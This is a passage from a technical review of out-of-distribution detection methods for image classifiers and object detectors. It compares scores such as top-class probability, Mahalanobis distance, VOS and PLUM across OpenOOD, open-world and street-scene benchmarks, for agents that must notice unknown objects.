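The last row shows that the image vectors contain most of the information needed and that the vocabulary is the main limit, but it is not a usable detector because a designer does not know these names in advance. The best vocabulary depends on the unknown objects. On a set of plant photographs unrelated to the ImageNet classes, the dictionary words gave an FPR95 of 1.2% and the close relatives gave 40.4%. Combining the two lists gave 5.2% on the plants and 58.8% on the off-list images, which may be a reasonable compromise for an agent that could meet either kind. Asking GPT-5.4 for more relatives stopped helping on the off-list images at about 20 to 40 per class.

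### Results on OpenOOD and its successors

Papers on OOD detection used to choose their own known and unknown datasets, which made their results hard to compare. OpenOOD runs about 40 methods on the same datasets with the same software. It uses separate classes for training outliers, tuning and testing, so that a designer cannot tune a method on the unknown objects it will be tested on. It also divides the unknown images into a near group and a far group. For CIFAR the division follows the images' content, but for ImageNet Zhang and colleagues based it on how well existing detectors did. The near group for ImageNet therefore contains the image sets that existing detectors did poorly on, which may not match a person's idea of similarity.

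The table gives AUROCs for CIFAR-10 and for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. ASH is a variant of the energy score that sets the weaker features to zero and rescales the rest before computing the logits.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Maximum logit | 87.5% | 91.1% | 76.5% | 89.6% |
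| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| OpenMax | 87.6% | 89.6% | 74.8% | 89.3% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8% | 96.0% | not tested | not tested |

On ImageNet, top-class probability scores about 10 points below ASH for far unknowns but only about 2 points below for near ones. OpenMax also compares better with top-class probability on far unknowns than on near ones. *RankOOD* (2025) reports that OpenMax's FPR95 on OpenOOD's far sets was 33.1%, slightly better than the 35.4% for top-class probability. On the near sets OpenMax was clearly worse, at 63.5% against 54.8%.

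These ImageNet results come from ResNet-50, an older network, and the ranking changes with a newer one. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) repeated the ImageNet test with a small Swin transformer. Averaged over the five unknown sets, top-class probability had an FPR95 of 57.9%, and the paper's own score had the best, 39.2%. ASH had an FPR95 of 94.8% and an AUROC of 45.4%, which is worse than guessing. If the paper follows OpenOOD in counting unknown images as positive, an agent that had to catch 95% of unknown objects would wrongly flag 58% of known ones with top-class probability and 39% with the best score.

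Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 scores on eight mostly recent classifiers and published the result for every combination. Their off-list images are a hard test because someone had mistaken each one for a known class. The table shows each score's average result across the eight classifiers. FPR95 here is the share of unknown images accepted.

| Score | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 78.4% | 74.0% |
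| Maximum logit | 73.9% | 74.3% |
| Energy | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 82.0% | 69.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 78.7% | 75.4% |
| Mahalanobis, vectors scaled to length one | 72.1% | 78.1% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, vectors scaled to length one | 70.3% | 79.6% |

With the best score in the table, a classifier accepts about 8 percentage points fewer unknown images than with top-class probability. That is a real improvement for a few lines of extra code, but an agent would still accept about 70% of unknown objects. Choosing the best of the 21 scores separately for each classifier would widen the gap only to 8.7 points, and a designer would need labelled unknown objects to make that choice.

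The older test sets also contain errors that distort the comparison. Some of their "unknown" images show an ImageNet object, so correctly accepting one counts as an error. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared 11 popular sets with small samples that other researchers had cleaned by hand. For their most accurate classifier, the best FPR95 averaged 22.6% on the full sets and 12.2% on the clean samples.

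A larger problem for an agent is that most of these tests use known images taken under ordinary conditions. In fog, an agent would raise many false alarms with almost any of these scores. A second version of OpenOOD's ImageNet test also counts blurred, restyled and newly collected images of known classes as known. In that version, the AUROC of top-class probability fell from 76.0% to 60.8% for near unknowns, and the AUROC of most other scores fell by more than 10 points too.

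Newer benchmarks extend the comparison beyond everyday photographs. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) uses OpenMIBOOD, which covers medical images, and ICONIC-444, the industrial dataset with the almond-sorting task. It also adds "extreme" unknowns from unrelated domains and notes that these are still difficult for some detectors. Because most methods were developed and tuned on natural images, the paper searches for new settings on each benchmark. A designer with no unknown objects to tune on may get worse results than this search does.

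### Changing rankings

Zhang and colleagues found no method that led on all their benchmarks. ASH was the best score on ImageNet with ResNet-50 but among the worst on CIFAR-10. The ranking of text-label methods also depends on the benchmark. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that ordinary classifiers trained on all of ImageNet typically do better than text-label methods on OpenOOD's near unknowns. On Rozumnyi and colleagues' images, text labels did better, with a best FPR95 of 51.2%, compared with 64.4% for the best ordinary classifier.

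The instability is worse for some scores than for others. The relative Mahalanobis distance with scaled vectors was within 2.3 points of the best FPR95 on all eight classifiers, which makes it a reasonable default for a modern network. ASH-S, a version of ASH, averaged 92.2% on the same images. The scores that alter individual features seem to depend most on the architecture, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that researchers designed most existing scores around convolutional networks such as ResNet. A designer who changes the recogniser should therefore retest the score as well as set a new threshold.

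### Better classifiers as an alternative to better scores

In *Open-Set Recognition* (2021), Vaze, Han and colleagues argued that much of the apparent progress in detecting unknown objects came from comparing new methods with poorly trained baselines. They trained three methods on the standard small benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for detecting unknown ones. Across architectures on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones.

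They then improved an ordinary classifier with longer training, more varied image augmentation and softened labels, and used its maximum logit as the score. This classifier beat the best published results on four of six benchmarks. When they gave the leading specialised method the same improvements, that method's advantage over the ordinary classifier was negligible.

Vaze and colleagues' theoretical explanation is weaker than their measurements. They suggest that more accurate classifiers are better calibrated, which makes low confidence a better sign of an unknown class. But calibration concerns only the known classes. It seems more likely that better training gives the network more features, which would fit the finding that extra training classes improved detection on CIFAR-100. Pre-training can also expose a network to the supposedly unknown classes. Vaze and colleagues acknowledge this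 for one of their models, whose results were unusually good.

The later results limit how far their conclusion applies. Zhang and colleagues compared ResNet-50 (76% accuracy) with two transformers (about 81%) and found no noticeable improvement in detection. Rozumnyi and colleagues' figures allow a more direct check. Between their least and most accurate classifiers, the AUROC of top-class probability rose from 71.8% to 74.4%, while that of the relative Mahalanobis distance with scaled vectors rose from 74.2% to 84.2%. The better classifier reduced misses with both scores, but the difference in FPR95 between them stayed at about 5.5 points, so the choice of score was no less important on these images.

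### Uncertainty, distance and being unknown

Li and colleagues make the more basic objection that no refinement of these scores can fully succeed, because uncertainty about the label and distance in feature space are both different from being unknown.

A classifier can be unsure how to label a known object. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several listed classes, such as a cup beside a bottle, and the classifier divides its probability between them. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with unknown images, scores based on logits had an AUROC of about 60%. Classifiers can also label unknown objects confidently. The same scores were close to guessing on photographs of striped textures. Across 14 models, their average FPR95 was above 60%.

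Distance scores fail when the network has not learned the features that set an unknown object apart. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Training did not require it to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog, so their features overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%. Combining this distance with top-class probability helped on some datasets but not on others. The logits also overlap where the features do, because the network computes them from the features.

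To measure how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled features of both known and unknown images. It did better than every existing score but still made errors. Even with the largest network they tested, its AUROC was more than 5% below a perfect score. A linear classifier can miss a difference that a curved boundary would find, so "irreducible", their term for this error, is too strong. The experiment is also somewhat encouraging, because it found a good deal of information that existing scores do not use. Choosing the most useful feature directions for a particular unknown dataset raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one unknown dataset made detection worse on others, so a designer cannot choose them in advance.

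Two common remedies also don't answer the objection. One is to measure disagreement among several plausible models, which should be high where training data is scarce. Li and colleagues found that this worked less well as they added training data for the known classes, because the models came to agree everywhere. The other is to estimate p(x), how common an input is among known ones, and flag rare inputs. Suppose a single measurement follows a bell curve centred on 0 for known objects and on 2 for unknown ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. Flagging the values rarest among known objects gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Flagging the highest values gives 92.1%, but choosing that rule requires knowing that unknown objects tend to score high.

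Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should try to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. This is the right quantity, but like Franc and colleagues' optimal rule, it depends on objects the agent has not yet seen. The objection shows that these scores cannot guarantee detection, but a score with an AUROC of 80% can still be worth having if responding to an alarm takes the agent little time or effort.

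### Evidence for the predicted class

The method that Chen and colleagues developed for high-scoring unknown objects asks whether the predicted class is "entitled to accept a sample". It applies four checks to the object's features:

- **Support:** the distance to the k-th nearest training image of the predicted class must be within a limit set for that class.
- **Uniqueness:** this distance, divided by the same distance for the closest rival class, must be well below 1.
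- **Local consistency:** most of the nearest training images must belong to the predicted class.
- **Prototype advantage:** the object must be clearly closer to the average of the predicted class than to that of any other.

The method turns each result into a strength s_j between 0 and 1 and uses only the weakest:

r_local = 1 − min_j s_j.

An average would let a strong result on one check make up for a failure on another. A second risk, r_res, measures how much of the feature vector falls outside the directions in which known training images vary. The object passes if

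α · r_local + (1 − α) · r_res ≤ τ,

where the designer sets α and the threshold τ from known images alone.

The table gives the share of unknown images with a confidence of at least 0.9 that each method accepted. All thresholds were set to reject the same share of known images. ViM is an earlier score that combines the logits with a measure like r_res.

| Known classes | Known images rejected | Top-class probability | Energy | ViM | Chen and colleagues' method |
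|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bird species | 41.1% | 26.1% | 33.3% | 24.6% | 19.8% |
| 50 aircraft variants | 69.8% | 32.6% | 46.6% | 9.7% | 7.1% |
| 500 ImageNet classes | 23.8% | 84.7% | 44.1% | 36.0% | 33.6% |

The method had the lowest rate in every row, but the aircraft result comes from a setting no agent could use, because the method correctly named and accepted only 27.0% of known aircraft. The four checks also contributed little to its lead over ViM on ImageNet, where the method put 80% of its weight on r_res, and r_res alone did slightly better, at 32.3%. The checks helped most on the birds, where r_res alone accepted 33.8%. Across all unknown images, not just the high-scoring ones, ViM accepted fewer than the method did on both aircraft and ImageNet.

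The proposal adds a way to identify objects that look familiar but lack support from the class the recogniser chose. An agent could treat these differently from objects that resemble nothing it knows, for example by looking more closely before acting on the label. The final decision still compares one number with a threshold, and OpenMax already tested an object against individual classes.

The rule for choosing α was designed partly from results on unknown objects. It finds the α that accepts the most correctly named known images, then moves it one step towards r_res. Chen and colleagues added that step because, in their own tests, the α chosen without it let through more high-scoring unknowns. The finished rule picked the best α on a set of car photographs they had not used to design it, which is encouraging but is only one further dataset.

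## Object detectors: unknown objects misnamed, ignored or flagged

The scores compared so far need an image of a single object, but a robot's camera captures a whole scene. HYDRA doesn't have to find the objects because Science Birds lists their outlines. Most other agents rely on an *object detector*, a model that finds objects in an image, draws a box round each and classifies it. This adds a new kind of failure, since the detector may miss an object entirely.

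A typical detector proposes many boxes that might contain an object. For each box, it adjusts the edges and computes a probability for every known class and for "background", which covers everything else. The box's confidence is the highest probability among the known classes. The detector then discards boxes whose confidence is below a cut-off, removes near-duplicates and returns the rest, often up to a limit of 100.

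The background option can lead a detector to ignore unknown objects. Training images contain many unlabelled objects outside the list, and training pushes the detector to call them background. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) write in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* that detectors explicitly learn not to detect such objects.

The table gives invented scores for the household robot with four known classes. The detector discards boxes scoring below 0.50, and the agent flags any remaining boxes scoring below 0.80.

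| Region | Best known class | Confidence | Background | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | bottle | 0.96 | 0.02 | accepted |
| Vase | bottle | 0.91 | 0.05 | accepted as a bottle |
| Stapler | can | 0.58 | 0.27 | flagged |
| Lower half of a bottle | bottle | 0.61 | 0.34 | flagged |
| Glove | cup | 0.22 | 0.71 | discarded |
| Fold in the tablecloth | bowl | 0.22 | 0.72 | discarded |

The detector misnames the vase and ignores the glove, and only the stapler reaches the agent as a possible unknown. Raising the agent's threshold to 0.95 would catch the vase but would also cause more false alarms. Changing that threshold cannot recover the glove, because the detector discards its box before the agent applies the threshold. Lowering the detector's cut-off to 0.20 would keep the glove, but also the fold in the tablecloth, which has the same confidence.

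Experiments often use high confidence cut-offs. Lee and colleagues used 0.57 for everyday photographs and 0.40 for driving scenes, the values that gave the best results on known objects. The detector must assign an unknown object to a known class with at least that much confidence before any score can flag it as unknown.

Detectors draw no box around many unknown objects. Ilyas and colleagues took a detector trained on ordinary street scenes and counted any box on an unknown object as a success, whatever its label. In RoadObstacle, a collection of photographs of obstacles on roads, the detector boxed 142 of 557 obstacles, or 25.5%. Even a score that perfectly separated known boxes from unknown ones would have missed the other three-quarters, because they had no boxes to score.

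### Low confidence on poor boxes and bare background

A detector may give a box low confidence because the box holds an unknown object, part of a known one, two objects at once or nothing. Researchers measure how well a box fits an object with *intersection over union* (IoU), the area shared by the box and the object's true box divided by the total area they cover. A box of the right size that sits a third of its width too far to the left has an IoU of 0.5, the usual minimum for a match.

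Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026), in *Beyond Known Objects*, compared a standard detector's confidence scores for known objects, unknown objects and background, counting poorly placed boxes as background. They measured the distance between two groups as the average amount one group's scores would have to shift to match the other's. The distance was 0.405 between known and unknown objects, but only 0.126 between unknown objects and background. Low confidence therefore separated unknown objects from known ones, but it was a poor way to tell unknown objects from background.

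The proposed remedy is a second score, *objectness*, which estimates whether a box holds any object, known or not. A small classifier computes it from the confidence, the size and position of the box, and the average strength of the active features. The method labels a box unknown if its objectness is high and its confidence is below 0.25. On a carefully labelled test set, it found 39.2% of unknown objects, compared with 37.6% for the best of four earlier detectors. Without confidence as an input, it found 34.7%.

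Confidence is therefore still useful in a detector if another score has shown that the box contains an object. Training the objectness classifier took only minutes and about 400 images, but those images needed labels on both known and unknown objects. The designers also used labelled unknown objects to choose the threshold of 0.25.

### Early tests and synthetic outliers

In 2020, Dhamija and colleagues drew attention to these errors in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*. Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2024), in *OSR-ViT*, summarise its main finding as a tendency of ordinary detectors to give unknown objects known names. Dhamija and colleagues also proposed a measure of the damage, *Wilderness Impact*:

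WI = FP_u / (TP_k + FP_k).

FP_u is the number of unknown objects that the detector reports under a known name, TP_k is the number of correct boxes on known objects, and FP_k is the number of other wrong boxes. Suppose a detector returns 100 named boxes on scenes without unknown objects, and 90 are correct. If it then reports five unknown objects under known names, WI is 0.05, and precision falls from 90% to 86%.

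As Inkawhich and colleagues point out, a detector in this early work only had to avoid giving unknown objects known names. A detector that ignored every unknown object would pass. For a driverless car, ignoring an obstacle is no better than misnaming it and may be worse, since a wrong name at least alerts the planner that something is in the way.

In *VOS*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried to teach a detector about unknown objects without collecting images of them. They illustrated the problem with a moose that a driving detector had confidently labelled as one of its known classes. Outlier exposure, described earlier, needs images of objects outside the known classes, whereas VOS (virtual outlier synthesis) generates feature vectors to stand in for such objects.

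During training, the method fits the same bell curves as the Mahalanobis distance, with a mean μ_k for each known class k and a shared covariance Σ. It draws random vectors v from each curve and keeps those in its thin outer region, where the density is below a small value ε:

N(v; μ_k, Σ) < ε.

These vectors stand in for unknown objects near the edge of the class. The detector computes an energy score for each vector and each real known object, using a learned weight w_k for each class:

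S = log(w_1 e^(z_1) + … + w_K e^(z_K)).

A small network converts S into the probability that an object is known. Training raises this probability for real objects and lowers it for the artificial vectors. In use, this probability replaces the confidence, and the designer sets a threshold on it as usual.

VOS had an FPR95 of 47.5% when the known data were everyday photographs and the unknown data were images from COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs. On an ordinary detector, the FPR95 was 71.0% for top-class probability and 56.9% for the energy score. On driving scenes, it was 44.3% for VOS, 80.9% for top-class probability and 60.1% for the energy score. With VOS, the detector remained as accurate on known objects as before.

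VOS changes how a detector scores a box but does not affect whether it draws one. After Ilyas and colleagues trained VOS on street scenes, it found 2.9% of the unknown objects in RoadObstacle, 17.3% in a second collection and 39.8% in a third. The ordinary detector found more in all three, although in the third it also drew nearly three times as many wrong boxes. FPR95 alone would not have revealed the objects VOS missed, because it leaves out every object without a box.

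### Detectors with an "unknown" output

In *open-world detection*, a task Joseph and colleagues proposed in 2021, a detector must box unknown objects, label them "unknown", and later learn their names from people. The usual tests introduce the 80 COCO classes in four stages. At the first stage, the images contain objects from all the later classes, but the detector has no labels for them.

To train the extra "unknown" output, many methods use unlabelled regions that look like objects as examples. Others learn a general objectness score from the known objects, relying on it to carry over to unknown ones. Researchers usually report *unknown recall*, the share of labelled unknown objects that a predicted "unknown" box matches.

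Recall does not penalise extra boxes, and *DualMem* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a great many of them among the "unknown" boxes of three strong detectors. The study counted a box as a success if it had an IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of a later class, and as background if its IoU with every labelled object was below 0.3. The remaining boxes overlapped an object too little to count as a match and too much to count as background. The table gives the results for the first stage.

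| Detector | Sought objects | Background | Known objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROB | 9.1% | 46.3% | 23.9% |
| OW-DETR | 2.1% | 66.9% | 18.7% |
| HypOW | 9.6% | 46.2% | 22.5% |

At each of the first three stages, fewer than 10% of each detector's "unknown" boxes marked a sought object, so an agent that stopped for every such box would nearly always stop for something else.

The background figures are probably too high, though. COCO has labels for only 80 types of object, so a box round a traffic cone matches nothing and counts as background, even though the cone is an unknown object. Zhang, Lu and Betz found many such gaps in an existing test set, and relabelling it raised its count of unknown objects from 433 to 1,853. *Attribution Gaps in Zero-Training LLM+OVOD Pipelines* (2026) reports a similar problem with a different kind of detector. Boxes with names from outside COCO's list matched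 a COCO box only 31.0% of the time, compared with 80.9% for names on the list, but most of the unmatched boxes were correct when checked by hand. Missing labels cannot explain the boxes on known objects, which made up about a fifth of the total.

Xiao and colleagues then built a filter that removes suspect "unknown" boxes without retraining the detector. It crops each box from the image and computes its features with SigLIP, a general vision-language model. It compares these with two stores of labelled examples, one of sought objects and one of background. For each store, it finds the 25 examples with the highest similarity a_i to the new box and computes

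ℓ = log((e^(a_1/T) + … + e^(a_25/T)) / 25), with T = 0.05.

The filter deletes the box if ℓ for the background store exceeds ℓ for the sought objects by more than a threshold τ. Xiao and colleagues set τ so that the filter would delete at most 10% of the sought objects in a separate set of examples.

| Detector | Background boxes per image, before | After | Boxes on sought objects deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
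| PROB | 7.35 | 3.04 | 6.4% |
| OW-DETR | 2.83 | 1.56 | 7.5% |
| HypOW | 5.23 | 1.76 | 22.6% |

With PROB, the filter reduced the number of background boxes per sought object from about five to a little over two. A threshold on PROB's own objectness score did much worse, leaving 5.85 background boxes per image and deleting 13.7% of the boxes on sought objects. The HypOW results show that the 10% limit can fail when the examples used to set τ differ from the detector's later inputs.

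The filter needs labelled examples of the objects that are supposed to be unknown, a limitation Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. The missing labels may cause further harm, because if the background store contains traffic cones, the filter will tend to delete boxes round them, and these tests would count each deletion as a success.

Xiao and colleagues also found that PROB had most of the information needed to separate sought objects from background. Its objectness score did so with an AUROC of 64.2%, but a linear classifier they trained on the 256 features behind that score reached 90.8%. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *NEST*, reached a related conclusion about missed objects by tracing unknown objects through a detector with a single "not known" output for both unknown objects and background. The detector drew a good box round 61% of the unknown objects and labelled it correctly, but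 dropped the box in the final selection because patches of background scored higher on the same output.

One method adds a branch that predicts each box's overlap (IoU) with the nearest object, and keeps the 100 boxes with the highest predictions. The branch learns only from boxes that overlap labelled known objects, since a box on an unlabelled object would wrongly count as a bad fit. A good fit looks much the same whatever the object is, so the predictions also work for unknown objects. Recall of unknown objects rose from 14.4% for the best earlier method to 42.5% on one benchmark, but only from 28.7% to 29.8% on another.

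Part of the gain came from filling more of the 100 places with "unknown" boxes. When Zhang, Gao and colleagues gave each method the same number of such boxes, theirs still found 1.2 to 1.6 times as many unknown objects. A better score can therefore recover an ignored object if it is applied inside the detector, before the final selection, whereas a confidence threshold on the finished list of boxes is applied too late to do so.

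### PLUM and comparison with similar boxes

PLUM, the method from Lee and colleagues mentioned earlier, ranks each box only against known boxes of similar size and contact with the image border. A distant car covers few pixels, and the image border may cut off part of another car, so their scores differ from those of a large car in full view.

They illustrate the idea with an invented case. Half of the boxes are small and half are large, and the score is a distance that should be greater for unknown objects. Known objects have an average distance of 10 in small boxes and 0 in large ones, with a standard deviation of 1. Unknown objects lie 2 farther out in both sizes. Within either size, the AUROC is 92%. If a designer pools all the boxes, half of the pairs compare boxes of the same size. In a quarter of the pairs, a small unknown object faces a large known one and always looks more suspicious.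 In the last quarter, a large unknown object faces a small known one and never does. The overall AUROC is

½ × 92% + ¼ × 100% + ¼ × 0% = 71%.

A single threshold that accepts 95% of known objects would be a distance of about 11.3. It would flag 10% of the small known objects and 76% of the small unknown ones, but no large objects of either kind. Separate thresholds for small and large objects would flag 5% of the known objects and 64% of the unknown objects of each size. This would raise the overall share of unknown objects caught from 38% to 64% with no increase in false alarms.

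PLUM computes its score in five steps:

1. It takes the features inside the box from the last stage of the detector's *backbone*, the general image-processing part, averages them over the box and scales the result to length one.
2. It measures the Mahalanobis distance from this vector to the nearest class mean. The means and the covariance come from the detector's own boxes on its training images.
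3. It assigns the box to one of eight groups, by four levels of size and by whether the box touches the border. A box of 224 by 224 pixels is at the third level, and halving or doubling its sides moves it down or up one level.
4. It subtracts the part of the score that a straight line in the logarithm of the box's area predicts, because size still matters a little within a group.
5. It ranks the result among known reference boxes from the same group, which gives a conformal p-value.

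In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the detector labelled a giraffe as a horse with 0.96 confidence. PLUM gave the giraffe a p-value of 0.002, compared with a p-value of 0.92 for a real horse.

The choice of layer matters as much as the ranking. The layers after a detector's backbone serve only to find and name the known classes, and they can lose the information that distinguishes a giraffe from a horse. On everyday photographs, measuring distance at the backbone instead of at a late layer added 15.7 points of AUROC, and ranking within groups at the late layer added 6.5. Both changes together added 34.5 points, because neither works well without the other.

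PLUM has the usual guarantee of conformal p-values, but for each group separately. Because the reference boxes may not be exchangeable with new ones, Lee and colleagues also proved a bound that does without that condition:

false-alarm rate in a group ≤ α + δ.

Here α is the target false-alarm rate, and δ is the largest amount by which the share of new known boxes below some low score exceeds the share of reference boxes below it. On images that the detector had not seen, δ in the worst group was between 21 and 49 percentage points with one common set of references, depending on the detector and the dataset. With PLUM it was at most 5.2 points, so a target of 5% could mean up to about 10% false alarms in that group. Fog or a new camera could make δ larger than it was on these images.

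The ranking made false-alarm rates more even across groups on everyday photographs, as it did on driving scenes. With a target rate of 5%, a single threshold on the distance flagged between 0.05% and 20.1% of known boxes, depending on the group, while PLUM flagged between 0.8% and 7.5%. The table compares AUROCs on the standard benchmark. SAFE, another published method, trains a small network on the detector's features.

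| Score | Everyday, COCO unknowns | Everyday, OpenImages unknowns | Driving, COCO unknowns | Driving, OpenImages unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 83.2% | 81.4% | 75.9% | 77.1% |
| Energy | 83.6% | 82.6% | 77.5% | 79.2% |
| Mahalanobis, late layer | 58.0% | 55.4% | 88.1% | 87.1% |
| VOS | 89.6% | 85.7% | 86.5% | 88.7% |
| SAFE | 78.6% | 90.7% | 92.0% | 95.3% |
| PLUM | 91.5% | 94.5% | 95.1% | 97.5% |

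PLUM needs no retraining and no examples of unknown objects, and it uses features the detector has already computed. Of these scores, it looks like the best replacement for a confidence threshold in an agent that already has a detector. When it accepts 95% of known boxes, it still accepts 44.2% of the unknown boxes in the first column, compared with 72.0% for top-class probability.

PLUM is weaker on small boxes and on objects cut off by the image border. In the first column, its AUROC is 84.8% for the smallest boxes away from the border. Some groups also have few references. The largest driving boxes away from the border have only 68, so PLUM cannot flag any of them at a target of 1%. A zebra that looked like a horse passed the test. PLUM also scores only the boxes that the detector returns, so it cannot flag obstacles that have no box.

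The ranking can discard useful evidence. With a second detector on driving scenes, about a third of unknown boxes touched the border, compared with only 2.7% of known ones, so touching the border was a clue that an object was unknown. PLUM is designed not to use this clue, and its AUROC was 94.4%, compared with 95.8% for the plain distance. That loss may not matter to an agent, because nothing suggests that unknown objects on real roads appear more often at the edge of the picture.

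### Flaws in the standard benchmark

Du and colleagues' experiments became the standard benchmark for this task, but their design makes the results hard to interpret. The known objects come from one collection of images and the unknown objects from another, and no image contains both. The benchmark counts every box above the cut-off on an "unknown" image as an unknown object. Inkawhich and colleagues call this assumption incorrect, since such a box may surround only background. A detector that flags the box still gets credit for finding an unknown object.

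Some boxes on the "unknown" images may even surround known objects. Du and colleagues checked these images by hand to exclude the known classes, but Lee and colleagues cite a later analysis that found known objects in them. The evaluation penalises a score for correctly accepting such an object as known.

A score can also do well by picking up differences between image collections, such as photographic style. Lee and colleagues tested for this by placing boxes of the same sizes on empty parts of the images. A score that depends only on the objects should have an AUROC of 50% on these boxes, but SAFE's differed from 50% by up to 44 points. When they took both the known and unknown objects from COCO, SAFE's AUROC fell by 28.4 points, which would leave it close to chance. PLUM's changed by only 0.6 points in that test, but it reached 73.5% on empty boxes when the unknown images came from OpenImages,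 so its result of 94.5% in the OpenImages column is probably too high.

The evidence on VOS's advantage conflicts. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which it largely disappeared when known and unknown objects both came from COCO, but in their own version of that test, the AUROC of VOS changed by only 0.1 points. The two studies may have selected their boxes differently. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the size of the advantage is uncertain.

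Inkawhich and colleagues propose mixing known and unknown objects in the same images and sorting every box into known, unknown or background by its overlap with labelled objects. They then measure separately how well a detector distinguishes known from unknown, unknown from background, and any object from background. This is closer to what an agent faces, but some objects are still unlabelled. They therefore avoid measuring precision on unknown objects, and no benchmark without complete labels can reliably measure how many of an agent's alarms would be false.

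### Detectors that take a list of words

An *open-vocabulary* detector takes an image and a list of words, and draws a box around each object that matches a word on the list. As with CLIP, the user can change the list, and an object is unknown if its name is not on it.

The failures are much the same as before. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2024) report in *From Open Vocabulary to Open World* that open-vocabulary detectors tend to misname unlisted objects that resemble a listed one and to ignore those that do not. In *OOVDet* (2026), a standard detector of this kind often gave unlisted objects a listed name with high confidence.

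An obvious remedy is to add a general word such as "object". When Li, Xiang and colleagues tried this with YOLO-World, a fast open-vocabulary detector, it found 16.6% of the unknown objects at the first stage of the open-world test. They did much better by changing the vector that represents the word. If w_0 is the vector for "object" and w̄ is the average vector of the listed names, they searched for

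w_U = w_0 − α · w̄ / ‖w̄‖,

where α sets how much to subtract. The subtraction moves the search away from what the known classes have in common, so that the general word no longer duplicates their boxes. Together with a check on each known class, this raised unknown recall to 73.5%, far above detectors without language training. That comparison flatters the method, because a model with broad training in images and text has probably seen most of the "unknown" COCO classes under their own names. Results on objects that are rare in such data could be much worse.

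The exact wording also matters. Ilyas and colleagues trained an open-vocabulary detector with an extra class for unusual objects and tried two names for it. Changing the name from "OOD" to "anomaly" raised the detector's score from 21.4% to 26.9% on one set of road images but lowered it from 27.4% to 25.7% on another. People find it hard to choose good words even when they can see the object. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), 16 participants typed descriptions of 507 objects for two detectors. The first description worked for 55.2% of the objects, and 78.3% had a description that worked within five attempts.

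A designer might lower the detector's threshold to catch objects that match the words only loosely. This keeps every existing box and can add wrong ones, so precision usually falls. *LexiDet-OVD* (2026) asked a detector only for things that were absent from 100 photographs, according to their labels. At a threshold of 0.10, 649 of 17,947 requests returned at least one box, for a total of 1,186 boxes, or about 12 per photograph. An agent with a long word list would regularly receive boxes for objects that are not there.

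The size of the drop depends on where the threshold starts. *ORIC* (2025) tested a newer detector, OWLv2, on objects in unusual settings. Precision was about 73% at thresholds of both 0.15 and 0.25, while a threshold of 0.35 missed too many objects. Published thresholds can be a poor guide for an agent that acts on each box. *LexiDet-OVD* uses a threshold of 0.001, which suits *average precision*, a measure that ranks boxes by confidence and averages precision over different levels of recall. Low-confidence boxes hardly affect that measure, but the agent would have to deal with all of them.

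### Street scenes and laser scans

Ilyas and colleagues' own method trains the detector to find unknown objects so that it learns not to ignore them. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street, got a list of 90, and used an image generator to add them to photographs of real streets. An open-vocabulary detector then tightened the box round each new object, discarded empty results and caught cases in which the generator had replaced a car with another car. They trained an ordinary detector on these images, with one extra class for everything unusual.

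On RoadObstacle, the share of unknown objects found rose from 25.5% to 85.2%. About half of the detector's boxes were correct (474 correct, 471 wrong), a far higher share than in the open-world tests. On RoadAnomaly, a collection of web photographs with less familiar viewpoints, it found 57.3% of unknown objects, slightly fewer than the ordinary detector's 60.9%, but drew only 1,222 wrong boxes, compared with 6,772. Average precision on known classes fell from 42.2% to 40.6%.

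Twenty of the 90 painted types also occur in the test images, which might have made the test too easy, so Ilyas and colleagues retrained the detectors without them. Average precision fell by at most 1.5 points with a detector that uses images alone. With an open-vocabulary detector, it fell by 3.6 points on one test set, but it fell slightly more when they instead removed 20 types that do not occur in the tests. The detectors seem to have learned something general about unusual objects on roads, and to have benefited from the variety of painted objects. It is unclear whether this would carry over to a kitchen, since the method depends on a list of things that are out of place.

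Many driverless cars also carry LiDAR, a laser scanner that records the surroundings as a three-dimensional cloud of points. *ALOOD* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026) compared scores for the boxes that a LiDAR detector draws in nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes.

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 44.6% | 88.9% |
| Maximum logit | 55.9% | 85.9% |
| Energy | 73.8% | 82.2% |
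| ALOOD | 37.3% | 90.2% |

Top-class probability beat the two scores that often replace it for images, in both versions of the detector tested, so a ranking of scores from photographs may not hold for another sensor. ALOOD trains a small network to match each object's features to a sentence such as "This object is a pedestrian", then flags objects that match no known class well. It does modestly better than top-class probability. Its average precision with unknown objects as the target was 21.5%, partly because they made up a small share of the boxes, and most of its alarms would still be false over much of its operating range.

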